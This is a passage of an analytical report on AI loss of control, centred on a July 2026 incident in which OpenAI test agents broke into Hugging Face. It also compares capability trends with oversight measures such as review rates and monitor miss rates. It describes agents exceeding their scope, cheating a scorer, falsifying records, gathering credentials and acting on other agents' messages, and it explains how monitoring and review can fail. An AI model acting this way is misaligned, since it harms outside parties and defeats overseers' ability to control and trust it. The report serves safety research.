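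The sources of evidence hardly overlap either. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of AI systems' tendencies or to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, which make up much of the review's evidence on deception and self-preservation. It relied more on incidents in real use, company information and cheating during its own hard tasks. Under Uuk and colleagues' rules, this evidence would probably score higher on external validity than any of the 19 studies, because it comes from the places where a rogue deployment would start. Outsiders can read the 19 studies and dispute their scores, but much of METR's evidence is confidential.

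Phuong and others found in 2025 that models were poor at stealth, and METR, using quite different methods, found in early 2026 that newer models still were. This agreement makes it fairly credible that models had this weakness up to March, but it provides little evidence about December.

### Whether the dangerous properties can be tested at all

A fully realistic test of autonomous replication would give a model its own weights and a connection to the open internet, and then see whether anyone could stop it. If the model succeeded, it would really have escaped. To avoid that risk, researchers use a sealed environment, but the better the seal, the less the environment resembles the real world. Uuk and colleagues therefore suspect that high external validity may be unachievable for the most dangerous properties. If they are right, strong evidence will never be available, and its absence will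 not mean that models lack these abilities.

Results from sealed environments are also hard to interpret. A model that fails to escape may be unable to, or may have recognised that it was being tested, while one that schemes may be acting out a story the experimenters wrote. Summerfield and others (2025) compare research on AI scheming with the ape language studies of the 1970s, and warn against reading human-like strategy into behaviour that has simpler explanations.

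METR got round the problem by testing the parts separately. A human played the misaligned agent, so Anthropic could learn about its defences without needing a dangerous model. The 32 strategies tested the models' judgement without letting them act on it. Companies mostly have their own models monitor one another, so a misaligned model might cover for its copies. They can similarly test for this by feeding the monitor invented records of misbehaviour and counting how many it flags. According to 80,000 Hours, companies mostly don't yet see such collusion as a current problem and have not run these checks at scale.

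Testing abilities separately can miss how they combine. Better judgement would help an agent choose a strategy, and might also help it keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning and prepare a consistent story for investigators. Every AI company is trying to improve its agents' judgement, and success could simultaneously weaken several of the barriers that METR found.

Robustness is easier to test realistically than replication is. A company could start a harmless unauthorised deployment on its own servers without telling its security team, and time how long the team took to find it and shut it down. Repeating the drill every six months with better-hidden deployments would give forecasters response times in hours. The drill would not show whether an agent would ever start such a deployment by itself. Evidence of that has to come from what agents do in ordinary use, and from accidents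 such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

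## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident measured against the definitions

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Both companies have since published timelines, and outside investigators have read many of the agents' records, which is enough to work out how long people were without control and what they could do about it. Even so, the incident counts as loss of control under some definitions and not under others.

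### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and meant each one to work alone, without open access to the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

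On 8 July, agents got onto the internet and set up an improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

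The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they could not do. Within hours they had worked out the codes that were supposed to prove success. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. Booth reported in July that the stolen information helped them score higher, but OpenAI's later account contradicts this.

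Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, when its monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. Its security team cut the agents off on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

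On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own systems. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. This was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

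The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also opened five datasets of test solutions. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and software it publishes, and no harm to customer data, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face reconstructed had failed. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the agents had only simulated every destructive command they sent to cloud services.

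### How long detection and stopping took

The time to detection depends on which unauthorised act starts the clock. OpenAI's table of events gives most of the times to the minute.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the agents' first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, to the alert of 19 July | Nearly 54 days |
| From their return to the internet, on 8 July, to the same alert | 11.5 days |
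| From their first access to Hugging Face's production data to their last recorded action there | About 58 hours |
| From the alert to OpenAI's first steps to stop the test | 5.6 hours |
| From the alert to the shutdown of the last known version of the research model's family | 10 days |

The top row understates how much OpenAI noticed. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents and their board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. In control-loop terms, sensing worked at least three times, and the failures came in deciding what the signals meant and who should act on them. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the July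 response did not know the significance of the agents' communication.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its servers but could not switch them off, and agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems for six more days. OpenAI, which could switch them off, did not know that it needed to. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the attack weakened. METR could not find out why, and the drop is not evidence of control unless somebody stopped the agents on purpose.

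OpenAI's first attempt at containment failed. The company took the compromised service offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and closed the routes it knew about, but agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service started.

The second attempt worked, but slowly. In the hours between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, but six days later they found another version and shut it down too. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests across the company.

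OpenAI has also locked away the research model and paused some training of newer models. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning in all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

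OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch something unfamiliar. The company already had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests.

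### What six days of investigation could establish

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed with the company on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards, and the company's response. METR could describe what the agents did and how they reasoned, but it did not assess whether OpenAI could have stopped them sooner, which matters more under most definitions of loss of control.

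The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board. Many records were too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any. The investigators couldn't question the main research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

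Agents falsified at least 96 of the records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but a better forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts to falsify records that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless METR's records came from a different source.

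OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's publication. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators also acknowledge that, as they wrote, they considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again.

### The verdicts

The level 2 verdict in the last row below comes from *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The other verdicts come from applying each text to the published facts.

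| Definition or scale | Was it loss of control? | Reason | Fact that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | Hundreds of agents broke their limits for days, and the first containment failed | Whether the effect on the EU market was large enough for a systemic risk |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 and Singapore Consensus | No | OpenAI had a clear way to regain control | A copy of the model still running elsewhere |
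| Somani and colleagues, RAND | Arguably | Oversight failed, with unintended consequences that may or may not have been potentially catastrophic | Whether the agents could have altered software that Hugging Face's users download |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents acted against their instructions and outside their scope | None likely |
| State of California, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act: loss-of-control rule | Not reportable | Nobody was hurt | An injury traced to the attack |
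| The same laws: deception rule | Probably not reportable | The agents falsified records to fool a scorer | Evidence that they also meant to defeat OpenAI's monitoring |
| FRONTIER Act, July draft | Unclear | The bill does not define the term | None, since the gap is in the wording |
| Google DeepMind's safety policy | Does not apply to events | The attack is only evidence of a relevant ability | Results of tests on the models' abilities |
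| Chin and colleagues | Yes | OpenAI failed to test its models without affecting outsiders | None likely |
| METR's "rogue deployment" | Yes, for the joint attack | OpenAI had started the agents but did not know about their attack or permit it | What staff who saw the earlier message boards understood |
| Stix and colleagues' damage scale | No, a Deviation | No published cost comes near $1.4 billion | The cost of OpenAI's paused training, if it counts |
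| IST's warning scale | Level 2, according to IST | Agents gained unauthorised access to real systems | Whether similar incidents become more frequent |

Most of the disagreement comes from two conditions. Definitions that require people to be unable to regain control exclude the attack, and so do those that require an injury or very large losses. Definitions that require only that people were unable to direct the agents include it. Only the discovery of an escaped copy of the model would bring the attack under the narrower definitions, and OpenAI's technical report mentions no copying of model weights.

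The California verdict is less certain than the table suggests. A lawyer could argue that an automated scorer is one of the "controls" in the deception rule, but the rule also requires an increased catastrophic risk, which would be harder to show. OpenAI's report does not say whether the research model's training passed the law's threshold. New York's law was not yet in force. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that EU reporting duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. An unreleased model may therefore fall outside them, even if it causes great damage.

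IST's level 2 rating seems too low by its own criteria. Two indicators in one system are enough for level 3, and IST found both unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation. IST published its rating on 6 August, before METR reported the falsified records, which are arguably evidence of a third indicator, deception. A literal reading of the criteria could support level 4, but level 3 fits better because people reversed the situation.

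The attack also went beyond the small rogue deployments that METR had thought plausible in February and March, because several hundred agents survived ordinary oversight for days. The comparison is imperfect, because METR had concentrated on agents working inside companies. These agents were in a test that OpenAI's monitors did not cover, so they had little need to hide.

The attack involved a loss of human control at two of the three possible levels. OpenAI lost control of the agents for at least 11 days, and by 19 July it had also lost exclusive control of part of its research infrastructure, where agents had administrator access. Hugging Face briefly lost control of some of its servers to another company's agents. The attack did not cause a comparable loss of human influence over society.

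### Whether the agents went rogue

Under a broad definition, the Hugging Face incident was not the first real-world case of loss of control, although observers told Booth that it was. After the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April. An OpenAI employee also told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Under a narrow definition, no case has occurred yet. OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot" and describes loss of control as a possibility.

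In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the system had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, and it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, replied in the same article that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even without malicious goals. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

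Both spoke a month before METR published its findings, which support Hobbhahn's account of what the agents had been asked to do. The agents' instructions told them to use one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and joined anyway. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. A few refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't", and some took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. The limits were therefore clear enough for some agents to recognise and follow.

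The evidence on motive mostly supports Woodward. Wherever METR saw agents reason about falsifying their records, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. But cheating on their own tasks doesn't explain why some agents ruined their own chances of success to get information for the group, or why others collected access and credentials with no clear use for their own task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". METR notes that agents may have taken such messages as instructions. If so, they did what they were asked to do, but the requests came from other agents, not from a person.

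The dispute is therefore partly about what "loss of control" means. Woodward was asking whether the agents had rebelled, but most of the definitions in the table depend only on what people could still do. The exceptions are California's deception rule and a few of IST's indicators. Someone can accept Woodward's account of the motive and still conclude that OpenAI lost control.

The agents' motive matters more for predicting the next incident. If they were only trying to pass a test, removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for giving up should make such attacks much rarer. If they had begun to seek access whether or not it helped with a task, those changes would help less. In OpenAI's experiments, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software that its customers' models use. OpenAI is now training its models to stop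 when a task is broken or impossible. If agents still collected credentials after such training, on tasks they could solve honestly, that would be evidence that cheating was not the whole explanation.

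## The gap between what AI agents do and what people can check

OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July, more than anyone at the company could have kept up with. People often describe this kind of problem as a widening gap between what AI agents can do and what humans can check. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Testing that claim would require measuring both capability and control over time. METR has a widely used measure of capability, but nobody has produced one for control, and it isn't obvious what it should track.

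### The capability line

METR measures an AI agent's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks that a computer can score, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

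The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 1/2 for any β.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the harder tasks because its previous set gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

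A 27-hour time horizon describes how difficult a task is, based on how long people take to do it, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Like new employees, the people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so someone who already knew the code would need less time.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 6 hours 45 minutes, 96% of one-hour tasks, and 99% of tasks that take about 16 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. A 99% horizon would probably be more useful to someone deciding how closely to watch an agent. They would also want to know how the agent fails, since a crash is much easier to notice than a program quietly deleting the wrong records.

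The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Human times are especially uncertain for long tasks. In the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, it had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

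Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

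METR can measure a time horizon only where a computer can check the answer, which is the largest limitation on comparing capability with control. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's time-horizon trend therefore describes the work that people find easiest to check, and no comparable trend exists for the work where they need the most help.

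### What to plot beside it

Stix and colleagues suggest examining an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, which can be done without knowing the model's aims. The deployment context is what people use the system for and the environment it works in. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. Permissions are its authorisations to use those resources and opportunities.

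At the dental software firm, the context is maintaining software that holds patients' records. A connection to the live database is an affordance, and the right to change records as well as read them is a permission. Stix and colleagues would have the firm ask whether the agents need the connection at all, and then give them only the permissions their work requires. The firm could count each month how many agents can change live records. A rising count would indicate growing danger even if no agent had yet misbehaved.

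Permissions are one of at least four candidates for the control line:

| Measure | Unit | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that a person reviews | Share of all actions | Whether the reviewer understood them |
| Time to detection | Hours or days from the first unauthorised act | Faults that nobody ever finds |
| Permissions granted | Number of agents able to do a particular kind of damage | How likely they are to do it |
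| Success in stopping a task | Share of unannounced stop orders that work within a set time | Damage done before anyone gives the order |

Companies publish little of this data. Detection times mostly become public after an accident, and even then they depend on the point from which they are measured, as in the Hugging Face incident. Data on permissions and review is better.

### How much autonomy users give agents

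Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions.

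The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but users mostly interrupted to get the work done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who interrupts because the agent has misunderstood a design may not notice that it has also copied a password. The study therefore shows that experienced users are still involved, but not that they would catch a dangerous action.

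Anthropic also analysed nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on more complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Claude made these classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not check the underlying records by hand. Some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

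The length of the longest turns is harder to interpret. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang".

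Agents could do more than people let them, which is only partly reassuring. Users can quickly give them more autonomy by changing a setting, without any new model. Anthropic's evidence that the models could handle more autonomy also mainly shows that they could finish the work. For example, its own employees stepped in 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Neither figure measures how often an agent exceeded its instructions without anyone noticing.

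Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stops more often than users interrupt it. These stops are useful, but they rely on the agent to decide when a person should check its work, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that they were out of bounds but continued.

### Reviewing 4% of the actions

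Suppose the AI agents at a large company take 50,000 actions an hour, and people review a random 2,000 of them, or 4%. One agent introduces a fault through a series of 20 actions, and a reviewer who saw any one of the 20 would recognise the fault. Each action has a 96% chance of going unreviewed, so the chance that all 20 go unreviewed is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. The reviewers therefore have about a 56% chance of finding the fault.

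The company then doubles the number of agents but keeps the same reviewers, who now see 2% of the actions. Their chance of finding the fault falls to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The reviewers are as careful as before, and no agent has become more capable or gained a new permission.

How much the extra agents matter depends on the kind of fault:

| Fault | Chance of finding it at 50,000 actions an hour | At 100,000 actions an hour |
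|---|---|---|
| A single action | 4% | 2% |
| 20 actions, any one of which reveals it | 56% | 33% |
| 20 actions that look harmless unless a reviewer sees at least two | 19% | 6% |
| 20 revealing actions an hour, for three hours | 91% | 70% |

Random review works fairly well against a fault that continues for hours, because reviewers get many chances to see it, but it hardly protects against a single destructive command. Doubling the number of agents weakens review most when each step of a fault looks harmless by itself, reducing the chance of finding the fault by about two-thirds.

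All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad action they see. If they recognised one only half the time, the chance in the second row would already be 33% before the company added any agents.

More reviewers would help, but they are expensive. At 30 seconds per action, 2,000 reviews an hour take about 17 people. For a 95% chance of finding the 20-action fault, the company would have to review about 14% of the original 50,000 actions, which would take 58 people. If it doubled the number of agents, it would need twice as many reviewers.

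The company could instead choose which actions people review based on their consequences. If 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the agents would take 400 such actions an hour at first and 800 after the expansion. Seventeen reviewers could check all of them and still have time for others. The share of actions that people review is a poor measure of control by itself, because reviewing 2% chosen for their consequences may protect the company better than reviewing 4% chosen at random. But only software can pick out the irreversible actions from 100,000 an hour fast enough.

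### What automated monitoring changes

An automated monitor can read every action, so adding agents raises its cost but does not reduce its coverage. Approval by people is a weaker check than it sounds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for approval. Most of those requests may be harmless, so a careful reviewer and one who clicks without reading could produce almost the same figure. To tell them apart, a company would have to plant some harmful requests. Willison accepts that an automated reviewer is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because people get tired of it.

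Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In August, Willison discussed a newer figure, that the reviewer would have failed to prevent 11% of the actions.

A monitor that misses 17% of bad actions can still miss all 20 bad actions in a single fault, because its misses may share a cause. If each miss were a matter of chance, the monitor would almost certainly catch at least one. But if it misclassifies one action as harmless, it will probably misclassify the other 19 for the same reason, and every copy the company runs will make the same mistake. The human reviewers in the example missed faults mainly because they never saw them, which the company could fix by hiring more people. Running more copies of a monitor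 that has already classified the fault as harmless would not help.

The monitor also creates work for people. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless action in 200. At 50,000 actions an hour, that makes about 250 false alarms, which the reviewers can easily investigate. They would reach their limit of 2,000 an hour when the agents were taking 400,000 actions an hour. With automated monitoring, the agents' activity could therefore double three times before the company again had to hire people, improve the monitor or leave alarms unread.

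The company still has to trust that the monitor covers everything its agents do and that people will act on what it finds, and neither was true at OpenAI in July. METR later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most capable models.

Verma's claim that detection lags behind capability fits these events, but a few bad cases do not establish a trend. Companies would have to publish detection times from regular drills over several years to show one. Plotted over time, these figures might look quite unlike METR's trend line, because a company can fix a blind spot in a week and then make no progress for months.

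### Delegating AI research

AI companies plan to delegate much of their own research to AI systems. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

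The eventual result could be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. It also warns that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It promises to slow or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough. Anthropic describes a similar direction, saying it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves".

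OpenAI's figures show how quickly the amount of work to check can grow. Before June 2026, its agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. To watch them all, each researcher would have had to monitor about three at once, full time. Running time is only a rough measure of output, because an agent may write code much faster than a person or spend an hour waiting for an experiment.

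People still guided the agents a good deal. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

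Judgement will probably be harder to hand over to AI than coding. Models remain weaker at it, as METR's trial with AI-designed tests showed. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

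AI may already be having a large effect on the pace of research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence METR could not publish also had several plausible interpretations.

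Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The central estimate supports Cotra's view, but the lower estimates do not.

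### Piper's argument that less oversight is the plan

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that the loss of oversight is part of what AI companies plan to do, rather than a side effect they might avoid. The companies intend to have AI systems do most of the work of developing better ones, and they hope to run more agents than people have the attention to follow. Piper expects that researchers will then mostly read reports on experiments that AI systems chose, carried out and summarised, and that each new model will make the reports arrive faster. In the end, people will depend on AI systems to tell them what is happening in the companies' data centres. Piper thinks the public would try to stop this if it understood the plan, and wants the government to regulate the companies.

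If the number of agents doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, people check a smaller share of the work. This is already happening, since OpenAI's ratio of agent time to human time more than tripled between the end of May and mid-August.

Piper's title is stronger than the argument supports. OpenAI says that its automated researcher would work under human supervision, and that people still set priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Piper shows that the companies expect to check less of what their agents do, which is a loss of oversight but not necessarily of control. This distinction is only partly reassuring because, as Wiener warned, people who cannot keep up with a machine may not know when to turn it off. Piper's timing also seems too early, since Piper says this is the plan for next spring but also quotes OpenAI's target of March 2028.

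The head of a company with 10,000 employees doesn't read their emails, and relies on managers, auditors and results. OpenAI could reply that large organisations have always worked this way, but thousands of agents may be copies of one model and share the same faults, which weakens the comparison. Employees differ from one another, and one who sees a colleague falsify a result may report it. In the July attack, only a few agents refused to take part.

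Oversight therefore depends largely on whether people can trust the agents' summaries. A company could test this by choosing 50 experiments at random each month, having people repeat them without using the agents' reports, and publishing how often the reports were right. If accuracy stayed high as the number of agents grew, Piper's argument would be much weaker. If accuracy fell, the company would be losing oversight even though its researchers were reading every report.

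Piper's argument also depends on whether OpenAI would slow down. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by a further 59%. But researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction, so the total computing power for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Restricting one model is therefore weak evidence that a company can slow its research as a whole.

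OpenAI reports another change that could be a sign of passive loss of control. Several teams have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Fewer people now come because agents are good at solving such problems, and one team has stopped holding office hours. This saves time and may do no harm, but it would matter if the agents became unavailable and the people who used to answer the questions had forgotten how. Counting how many actions a person reviewed would not reveal this loss of skill.

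### One gap or several

Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, review as a percentage, and permissions as a count. These units can't be subtracted from one another, so "the gap" between capability and control is a metaphor for several quantities, which do not always change in the same direction. In Anthropic's data, experienced users approved fewer actions but interrupted more often. At OpenAI, monitoring became stricter after July while the company continued to delegate more research. A claim that the gap is widening can be checked only if the measures are specified.

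Capability and detection can be compared in the same units for a particular kind of harm. Suppose an agent at the large company could copy the whole customer database in 10 minutes, and the company would need 40 minutes to notice and stop it. The gap is 30 minutes. A year later, a faster agent needs only 2 minutes, but better monitoring lets the company notice and stop the copying in 5. The agent has become five times as fast and the company eight times as fast. The gap has shrunk to 3 minutes, but the agent can still copy the whole database before the company stops it.

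The company is protected only if it can stop the agent before the copying is finished. It could do this without detecting the copying any sooner, for example by limiting each agent to a hundred customer records an hour.

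## Gradual loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in work, government and culture, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that it could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its operators asked, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

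### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, partly because people put deliberate pressure on them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A café serves customers because they have money, and they have money mainly because employers need their work. A government that needs skilled workers, soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to run schools even if its leaders care little about children. It also needs consent, because no tax office could collect from a population that refused to pay. Beliefs and songs spread only by holding people's attention, and an ideology that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people matters more than deliberate pressure, and that people overlook it because no society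 has ever been without it.

AI could remove the need for human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI that did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply would leave them little other work to move to. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to companies that didn't, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. Some of this change could come before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to do most accountancy within ten years has less reason to train as an accountant, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to use AI.

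Deliberate public pressure on institutions would then weaken too. A strike hardly threatens an employer who can replace the strikers overnight, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies loses little revenue by neglecting its citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police who are willing to obey, but automated forces would remove that restraint. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI would supply those more effectively.

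The last premise is that people could not rely on the economy, culture or the state to make up for influence they lose in the other two. Suppose AI puts half of a country's workers out of a job, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a generous income. Citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the country protects people's incomes by relying more on the state's goodwill. Rules against AI-written propaganda would have a similar drawback, since they would give officials more power over what citizens read.

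*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point for the loss of human influence, because culture gives people the values with which they govern the economy and the state. It says that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, too early to cover most of the period the claim is about.

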